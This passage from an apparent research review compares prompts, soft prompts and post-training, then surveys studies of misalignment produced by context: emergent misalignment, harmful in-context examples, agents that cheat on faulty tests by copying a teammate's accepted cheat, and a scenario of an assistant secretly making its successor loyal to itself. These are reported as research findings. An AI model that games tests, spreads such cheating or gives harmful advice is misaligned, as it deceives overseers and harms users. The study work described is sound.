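The first prefixes matched full training on some tasks. Li and Liang tested them on GPT-2 and BART, two early models without instruction training. On the restaurant descriptions, a prefix for the medium-sized GPT-2 scored 69.7 BLEU, compared with 68.2 for training all the weights. The prefix had about a thousandth as many adjustable numbers. On news summaries, prefixes for BART did slightly worse than full training. On unfamiliar topics, prefixes for the medium GPT-2 scored 45.6, compared with 27.7 for full training. With the large GPT-2, the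 lead shrank to 47.7 against 43.1.

Learning only the embeddings worked much less well than learning the full prefix. On the restaurant task, one vector scored 48.1, ten scored 62.2 and twenty scored 61.9, so adding more vectors did not close the gap. Li and Liang concluded that text prompts must do worse still, because text is a special case of such vectors. Their conclusion holds only for text of the same length, and only if training found the best vectors.

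Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for T5 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The prompts performed clearly worse than full training in the small models but matched it in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. In that model, even a soft prompt made of a single learned vector gave strong results.

The success of soft prompts also depended on the frozen model's original training. T5 had learned to fill gaps marked by placeholders and had never produced ordinary continuations of text. With soft prompts, several mid-sized T5 models never produced a valid answer on many tasks and scored 0%. Lester and colleagues therefore trained the models further on ordinary text continuation, for a tenth as many steps as the original pre-training, and used these adapted models for their main results.

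### Base models as assistants

Developers normally use post-training to turn a base model into an assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to get the same result from a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL. The prompt contains general rules for a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three questions with example answers. The answers open in a friendly way, list detailed points and end with a summary. One question asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy and constructive advice instead.

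They tested three base models on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to 200 harmful ones. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5:

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL, three examples | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
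| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The two stronger base models scored higher with the prompt than their post-trained versions did. Safety ratings changed the most. Llama-2-7B's rose from 1.57 with the simple template to 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight. Because the prompt demonstrates how to refuse a harmful request, these ratings show that the base model can imitate a refusal, but not that it would refuse without a demonstration. Lin and colleagues also found that the open models remained weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL, and they do not recommend it as a replacement for training on such tasks.

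### Where the prompted models fell short

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 again scored the answers, this time out of 10.

| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: post-trained | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: post-trained |
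|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than post-training on first answers only for the two models in the top rows, both of which Lin and colleagues had also used. With URIAL, the newer Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 scored about a point below their post-trained versions on first answers and three to four points below them on follow-ups.

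The follow-up gap arises partly because the prompt's examples all stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the original examples unchanged and added three new ones with two exchanges each, the score rose to 6.71. The post-trained version scored 7.73. First-answer scores leveled off after 10 to 30 examples. Searching for the most useful extra examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.81, still below the post-trained model's 8.27.

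Some of URIAL's success comes from the decoding settings, which are not part of the input. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding, and their code penalized repetition. With these settings, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

Zhao and colleagues also compared using the same examples as a prompt and as training data. For first answers, the two methods did equally well on Mistral-7B v0.2 with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and training needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. Training generalized better to follow-ups on both models, even though the examples contained only one exchange each.

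### Optimized text against reinforcement learning

All these prompts were for base models. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) started from a post-trained model, Qwen3-8B, and tested whether better instructions could improve it as much as reinforcement learning. A language model reads records of attempts at a task, along with scores and written feedback such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on a small batch of examples, it joins a pool of candidates. The method mostly builds on candidates that score best on at least one validation example, so a prompt that solves an unusual case can remain in use even if its average score is low.

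The comparison method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
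| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

GEPA's largest leads came on the two document tasks, where the model performed a specific step in a larger system. For one step of the HotpotQA system, the original prompt was a single line naming the input and output fields. The prompt optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini stated that the first search had already found some documents and that the new query should target the missing ones. Much of the gain may therefore come from describing the model's task to it. The prompts optimized for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points, which suggests that they contained information about the tasks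 and did not only exploit quirks of one model's weights.

Reinforcement learning did better on AIME, where a description of the task adds little. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the six-point lead amounts to fewer than two of them. Small leads for prompt optimization are no more reliable. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) introduces a simpler prompt optimizer that matches or beats GEPA on six public benchmarks, and reports that the gain from a single run can fall within random variation.

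GEPA also received written feedback in the comparison, while GRPO received only scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that strong results from few attempts may reflect richer feedback, and that reinforcement learning may win only because the prompt search missed a behavior that some prompt could have produced. It also cites a 2026 study in which a simple prompt search was competitive overall but GRPO did better on some tasks.

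### Two fixed tokens and a mathematics problem

In mathematics, a very short input can recover much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's reply and let the model write the rest. When Olmo-3-7B's replies began with a period and a blank line followed by "Okay", its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting Qwen3-14B's replies with "Alright" and a comma raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%.

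The same two tokens preceded every answer, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 they carry only about 33 bits, so the ability to solve the problems must have come almost entirely from the weights. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first few tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text.

"Okay" has this effect because of the training data. It opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples that Olmo's developers added late in pre-training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout those data and repeated this stage of training on a smaller scale. When replies began with "Chicken", accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% after the same training on unedited data. This is strong causal evidence that a prompt can select a pattern learned from a particular kind of document.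 None of the openings they tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

The opening also affected refusals. On 200 unsafe requests, Olmo's base model gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time when its response began with the blank line and "Okay", and 42.4% of the time when it began with "Okay" and a comma. The model tended to reason about the request before answering when given the blank-line opening, but went straight to the answer when given the comma.

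An opening word helped much less in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems, which are harder than most of MATH-500. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, an increase 35% as large.

To locate the rest of the gain, Zhang and colleagues ran both models side by side and used the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed about the most probable next token. They replaced about 4% of tokens this way, which brought accuracy to 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The later replacements contributed more than the opening did, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their effect. The procedure isn't prompting, because it needs the trained model at every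 step, but it shows that a good opening can miss much of the gain.

The two studies don't agree completely, since Wang and colleagues' opening raised Qwen3-14B to the level of its trained version on AIME 2024 as well. The studies differ in model size, reinforcement learning data and maximum answer length (31,744 tokens for Wang and colleagues, 8,192 for Zhang and colleagues). Neither study shows which of these differences matters most.

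### Putting a trained model's skill into a soft prompt

Learned vectors can recover more than an opening word. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, tested this in 23 settings that covered mathematics, coding and multi-step agent tasks. Each setting paired a model of 7 to 35 billion parameters with a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning. The researchers collected the trained model's answers, in most cases keeping only the correct ones, and learned a soft prompt of 256 vectors that made the frozen original model more likely to produce them.

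The soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the gain from training in 22 of the 23 settings. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it raised Qwen3-32B's score from 24.9% to 45.7%, while the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 44.1%. The highest recovery, 200%, is less impressive than it looks because it comes from a test with 89 tasks on which training had added only 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues also chose some of the reported prompts by their scores on the test itself, which makes the results somewhat too favorable.

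Even so, soft prompts came much closer to weight training here than in Li and Liang's tests, where learning only the embeddings did much worse than learning a full prefix. In these much larger models, learning only the embeddings was enough to reproduce most of what reinforcement learning had added.

For one mathematics model, a soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the frozen and trained models' next-token predictions, mainly by making the model question and check intermediate results. Written instructions to check its work closed at most 2.1%, though no one searched thoroughly for the best wording, so better instructions might do more.

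The soft prompt may also have supplied part of the skill. In a model whose vectors each contain 4,096 numbers, 256 vectors take up about two megabytes. A prompt of only 32 vectors still recovered 90% of the gain for the mathematics model, but even that carries far more information than two tokens. In every case, someone first had to train a model by reinforcement learning to obtain the answers, so the method does not show that anyone could have found these prompts without that training.

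### Whether alignment training is superficial

The superficial alignment hypothesis offers one explanation for why prompts can replace so much training. It holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training. The original 2023 version also says that alignment training teaches the model which style and format to use with users. Its proponents had turned a 65-billion-parameter base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 training examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues group the evidence for the hypothesis by what was enough to adapt a model: a few examples, a few changed parameters or a prompt.

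Lin and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of base and post-trained models. They had Llama-2-7B's chat version answer 1,000 requests, and at each position they checked how the base model ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while facts tended to appear where the models agreed.

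This evidence is weaker than it seems because the base model was given the chat model's text up to each position, so it did not have to find the right direction on its own. In the AIME experiment, a similarly small share of tokens accounted for nearly all the improvement from reinforcement learning. A word like "However" may seem stylistic but still determine what the rest of the answer says.

Zhao and colleagues found better support by varying URIAL's prompt. When they showed Mistral-7B v0.2 only the three example answers, without the questions, its first-answer score was 6.94, almost the same as the 6.99 with both. The model apparently took mostly the form of a good answer from the prompt. But the content of the examples also mattered, since the score dropped to 5.04, below the 6.52 without any examples, when they paired each question with the answer to a different one.

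The results fit a moderate version of the hypothesis. Base models can already answer single questions competently, and some can solve many mathematics problems that they usually get wrong. The claim that post-training adds only style is harder to defend, given the large gaps on follow-up questions for Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 and the AIME gains that an opening word did not reproduce. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite critics who make the related objection that performance on many tasks keeps improving with substantial further training. These gaps don't prove that the base models lacked the abilities, because nobody has tried every prompt.

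The experiments on post-trained models provide little evidence for or against the hypothesis. GEPA's prompts and the soft prompts learned from reinforcement-trained models acted on weights that post-training had already changed, so their success can't show what pre-training alone had taught.

The hypothesis's distinction between pre-training and post-training is also less clear for newer base models. Olmo's developers put synthetic reasoning examples into the last part of pre-training, so a base model that reasons well after "Okay" may have learned to do so from the kind of data that developers once used only in post-training.

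"Alignment" in this debate mostly means following instructions in a pleasant style. The safety ratings cover single replies to openly harmful requests, and a model could score well without having a stable disposition to behave well.

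## Misaligned behavior produced by context alone

Some inputs still get post-trained models to do things their developers trained them to refuse. A single harmful answer is weak evidence of misaligned behavior, because the model may just have done what the input asked. In this section, bad behavior counts as misaligned only if it carries over to situations that the context did not show. For example, if the context contains reckless investment tips and the model adds another, it has only continued the pattern. If it then advises someone who feels lonely after moving abroad to cut off their friends, the bad behavior has carried over to a new situation.

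The tests also need a definition of misaligned behavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical actions, but not if it only expresses a wish for more power.

### From narrow examples to unrelated questions

Researchers first saw this kind of spread after training that changed a model's weights. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a version of OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers to test questions more than 95% of the time. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or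 education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

Later in 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that misalignment spread in a similar way with frozen weights. They put harmful examples from a narrow domain in the prompt, then asked about other subjects. They attributed the result to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that the effect grew when instructions gave priority to the context.

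In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect with more controls. Their prompts contained eight questions with harmful answers, either risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, followed by a new question. They drew ten separate sets of eight examples for each subject and asked the same 64 questions after each set. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

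Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial examples and 32.3% after the sports examples. In an earlier run without examples, none of its 256 answers was misaligned. Because some of the 64 questions concerned money or danger, Liu and colleagues also calculated the rates for the 35 that did not, and found them nearly as high, at 28.6% and 31.4%. The examples made the answers worse on only 21 or 22 of these 35 questions. Human raters who did not know which prompt had preceded an answer found about the same rates as the model that graded the answers.

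Most of the other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, showed no such effect. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller one, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weak one after examples of false beliefs. Several open Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect of the financial examples was strongest with two to eight of them and weakened with more, as refusals increased. If each example only added evidence for a badly behaved component, as in Wolf and colleagues' mixture, more examples should have strengthened the effect.

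### The same harmful text in different roles

Liu and colleagues also presented the same harmful answers in other ways. When they appeared as excerpts from documents, Gemini's misalignment rate was below 1% for both subjects. A more detailed test used one set of financial examples:

| How the prompt presented the eight harmful answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| As example replies by the assistant | 37.5% |
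| As documents to consult | 0% |
| As questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| As questions and answers about other people's cases | 0.8% |
| As a log of the assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| As the same log, with a request to continue the pattern | 52.3% |
| As documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The model therefore needed both harmful content and a sign that it should continue in the same way before its behavior changed. When it was asked to continue the pattern after harmful financial documents, 54.3% of its answers to the 35 unrelated questions were misaligned. After harmless documents of the same length, the same request produced no misaligned answers.

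Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce the same result. A model that obeys a request to continue a pattern will do so whether the pattern is harmful or harmless. The first row of the table is better evidence of a spontaneous spread because the prompt contained no such request, although its format still encouraged the model to continue the series of replies.

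### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

The bad example can also come from another model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with AI agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The agents got programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code specially for the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

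When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier code, which showed whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The agents working alone are not a perfect comparison, because the teams' instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That sentence had a large effect even without a cheat to copy. Of the single agents given it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. In another experiment, which varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the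 faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The cheating also carried over to new tasks. Some agents solved a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the carryover depended mostly on the earlier text remaining in the context.

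This spread is narrower than the one in Gemini. Both tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid did not check whether the agents also became dishonest or malicious elsewhere. Cheating also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbors' unlabeled code, cheating on one problem rose to 30% within a few rounds when no one posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

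### Imitation, permission and role-play

The experiments rule out word-for-word copying as an explanation for the models' behavior. Gemini's answers were about subjects that the examples never mentioned, and in Vaid's first experiment every cheating agent wrote its own code. The models could still have imitated something more general in what they had read, such as a habit of giving reckless advice.

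Vaid used labels to test whether agents copy whatever they see. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, although the code was the same. The agents therefore responded to signs of approval as well as to the example. But approval can't fully explain the cheating, because in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record also gave agents a method, since it contained working code for a test that no honest solution could pass.

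Neither explanation requires a misaligned mode. An agent might take the acceptance as a sign that the people in charge did not mean the rule strictly, and so be wrong about what they wanted without intending any harm. Vaid looked for signs of perceived permission in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. On a scale where 0 was the level when working alone and 1 was the level after a statement that cheating was allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabeled one 0.35. The difference fits the permission explanation, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably.

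Role-play is another possibility, especially for Gemini. The examples may have cast the assistant as a reckless adviser, leading the model to write what such a character would say. The results for the documents and the negative examples fit this reading, because those prompts contained the same advice without assigning it to the assistant. Liu and colleagues also tested a system message stating that the harmful block was untrusted evidence. Misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to none in 105 for each combination of attack and subject, so the behavior depended on how the model interpreted its task.

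A user who follows the advice is just as badly off if the model is role-playing. Calling the behavior role-play also leaves open whether the reckless character was already in the weights. The model's answers alone can't settle this, so researchers have also looked at its activations.

### Traits and characters in the activations

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding such vectors, and *Persona Matters* (2026) describes a version of it. For each trait, the researchers write five system prompts that encourage it and five that encourage its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of prompt, and another model checks that the answers show the intended trait. Like most steering vectors, the persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the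 two groups of answers.

Chen and colleagues found such vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Steering with a vector produced the corresponding behavior. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that training data, system prompts and examples in the context could shift a model along the same vectors. This is the most direct evidence from model internals that context and weight training can act on the same traits.

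Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the features behind emergent misalignment without choosing the traits in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into a few active features from a learned set, in this case of about 2.1 million. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one.

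Wang and colleagues named the strongest feature "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In ordinary web text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. The researchers infer that pretraining teaches a model various characters, some of them misaligned, and that narrow fine-tuning can strengthen a misaligned one because this makes the bad training answers more probable.

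OpenAI's follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the features that became less active after fine-tuning. The feature whose activity fell most is normally active at the start of each assistant reply. Restoring it brought the misalignment score of every fine-tuned model below 1%. Suppressing the features that best restored good behavior often did little to cause bad behavior in the original model. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve both strengthening a bad character and weakening the usual one.

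Strong steering with any feature might produce strange and occasionally malicious text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, checked this by steering three open models with 50 random features each. At the best steering strength that kept the text coherent, the random features averaged at most 0.2% misaligned answers, while features chosen for their meaning averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%. Most of the chosen features did little, but one in a fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on bad advice.

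Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated the effective features most strongly, many of which were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' prompts, harmful text changed Gemini's behavior when it appeared as the assistant's replies but not when it appeared as a document.

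These findings support the claim that the weights encode misaligned characters. Like other steering results, they do not show that a prompt can produce the same behavior, let alone that eight examples are enough.

### The persona selection account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, combine many of these results into what they call the persona selection model. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, because predicting their words requires it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, an AI assistant's behavior depends largely on that character's traits, and all its behavior, good or bad, is a kind of role-play.

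One can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Unrequested security holes suggest someone malicious or careless. If the request asks for insecure code, the same answer suggests only someone who follows instructions. Training on examples with these requests does not cause broad misalignment, even though the code is identical. This supports the account, because a model that only learned to reproduce bad code should have changed in the same way in both cases.

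The account also predicts that context can move a model away from its default persona, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in activation space that tracks how close a model is to this persona. Deliberate prompting can move a model away from it, and so can some natural conversations, such as emotional ones. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

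They are unsure how complete the account is, because something other than the Assistant or any other character might also drive a model's behavior. They also note that researchers may find it easier to interpret features reused from pretraining than features created by post-training, which would make the evidence look more favorable to the account than it is.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against explaining emergent misalignment as a switch to an evil persona. They used the base model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and a score for evil. A complete change of character should have affected all questions more evenly.

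Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two kinds of prompt, using 2,000 chatbot questions and four open models. The average evil score, out of 100, was 28 after fine-tuning, 50 with a system prompt telling the model to be evil, and 17 after eight examples of evil answers. The average correlation between the evil score and distance to the insecure-code data was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with the system prompt and +0.43 with the examples. They conclude that fine-tuning and persona prompts work differently. But neither prompt contained the insecure-code data, and a fair test of the eight examples would have measured the distance to those examples.

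Another of their results is stronger evidence against the idea of a single evil mode. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the activation direction associated with its misalignment lowered the share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction found after training the same original model on insecure code, the share rose to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had strengthened the same character in the same way, removing either direction should have lowered the share.

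### Changing what pretraining text says about AI

If pretraining supplies the characters, changing the training text should change how an assistant behaves by default. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

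They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, for example, the assistant designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action:

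| Pretraining text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, and it extended to situations they did not cover. The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is much weaker. A model that ignored the content of the questions would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the increase from 45% to 51% only brought the model to chance. There was no increase on the other questions. The drop after filtering is better evidence that ordinary text about AI makes an assistant's choices worse.

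The benefit lasted through post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included documents about aligned AI. The model trained with documents about misaligned AI was also better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training.

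These results show that pretraining text can set the starting rate of an assistant's bad choices. They do not show that those choices belong to one coherent pattern, because each question was a separate choice between two written options. The main tests also did not measure how much bad context it would take to change the choices. In an additional experiment, the low starting rate from pretraining on good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment after fine-tuning.

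The effect may also depend on the later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several studies that inserted such documents between pretraining and post-training. In one, the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. In another, the improvement tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and the documents brought no clear benefit in realistic conversations and agent tasks. A third found positive effects in several settings, but they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure.

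## Whether reachable behavior shows a latent mode

A prompt can bring out a book passage, a friendly assistant or reckless advice, but these results differ in how much they reveal about the weights. The argument from a reachable behavior, B, to a latent mode has four premises:

1. Some input makes the frozen model behave in way B reliably.
2. The input does not itself spell out B.
3. A model trained differently would need a longer input to produce B.
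4. B stays coherent in new situations.

If all the premises hold, the weights probably encode B as a mode. The premises don't prove this, but they do rule out other explanations: that B was a fluke, that the input supplied it, that almost any network would have produced it, or that it was an isolated behavior.

### Reliability is cheap

To show that a prompt works reliably, a tester fixes it in advance, draws many outputs and compares the rate of B with the rate without the prompt. The objection is that almost any behavior might pass this test. In *Eliciting bad contexts* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Geoffrey Irving, Joseph Bloom and Tomek Korbak ask how to find inputs that make a model misbehave. A commenter replied that control over a single input vector can dictate about 124 output tokens half the time, and that a model therefore can't count as misaligned just because one input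 leads to bad behavior.

Universality proofs add little to this objection, because they concern specially built transformers. The commenter's point about real models is harder to dismiss, and the best response is to restrict the input. Another commenter suggested searching only for text to which a language model assigns high probability, which excludes learned vectors and gibberish. But such text can still include an explicit request for B, so reliability is weak evidence without the other premises.

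### Whether the input spells out the behavior

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) deals with the same problem for skills. It counts a model as having a capability if the model shows it after some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't contain a French–English dictionary.

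Behavior reached by a prompt is no evidence of a latent mode if the model merely copied it from the prompt, and it can be weaker evidence if the prompt contains a long list of examples. The best way to address this objection is to compare the number of bits in the prompt with the number in the output.

For conduct, a low bit count isn't enough to show a latent mode. "Act like a ruthless villain" is short and describes no particular action, so it would pass the translator test. Its success shows that the model knows a lot about villains, but is little evidence of how the model behaves when nobody asks for one. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes a persona from the system prompt that elicits it, and notes that the same persona can score low under the default assistant prompt and high on request. A prompt that elicits B without mentioning it is better evidence. One example is the two-token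 opening that made a base model solve mathematics problems.

### The missing control model

The third premise needs two models that differ only in training related to B, and an equally thorough search on each for the shortest prompt that produces B. Suppose the shortest prompt found takes 40 bits for the model under test and 400 for the control. The 360-bit difference estimates how much information the extra training stored about B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using a related measure to decide whether to release a model's weights. If the weights contain little information about an unsafe task, releasing them does not make the task easier.

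Both prompt lengths are only upper bounds, so the difference between them can be too large or too small. Because prompt search is NP-complete, no fast general method is likely to find the shortest prompt.

Nobody seems to have made this comparison for misaligned conduct. The closest experiment is by Tice and colleagues, whose models differed only in how their pretraining text described AI. They introduce the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws from when a prompt gives it a persona. They measured how often each model chose a misaligned action after the same short prompt, but not how long a prompt was needed to elicit one.

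Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) matched models even more closely in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short first-person comments, written to follow a set of values, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only at the end. Both models had the same training tokens and post-training. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained on the comments throughout made risky choices in moral dilemmas less often, by 19 percentage points. A third model was given the harmful documents in the data as input but was never trained to predict them. If someone compared the prompts each model needs to produce harmful behavior, this third model could serve as a control for the claim that ordinary pretraining stores harmful characters.

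Without such a pair, the best available controls are weaker, such as a network with random weights or a search for prompts that produce an equally complex, invented pattern of behavior. Neither can show which part of the training data mattered.

### Coherence and role-play

Minder and colleagues define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. People can write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values stay the same, so persona and situation together predict behavior. This suggests testing for a mode by observing the model in some situations and using the results to predict what it does in others.

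In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with ordinary personas, such as people who like or avoid risk. They changed one attribute at a time, measured how much a model's choice between two answers shifted, and compared the shifts before and after post-training. In two of seven model pairs, patterns estimated from 181 questions predicted results on 45 new questions significantly better than a single overall multiplier did. But after they reworded the prompts, a newly estimated pattern predicted results better than a rescaled version of the old one in all six pairs tested. They call such effects "predictable without being portable". A test of coherence should therefore vary the wording as well as the subject.

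A model that gives harmful answers in many subjects may not have a consistent character either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code or on bad security or legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave harmful answers. When asked to pick its own answer from a pair, the insecure-code model was right 97% of the time if its answer was harmless and 14% if it was very harmful. Fine-tuning produced these patterns, and a prompt might produce different ones.

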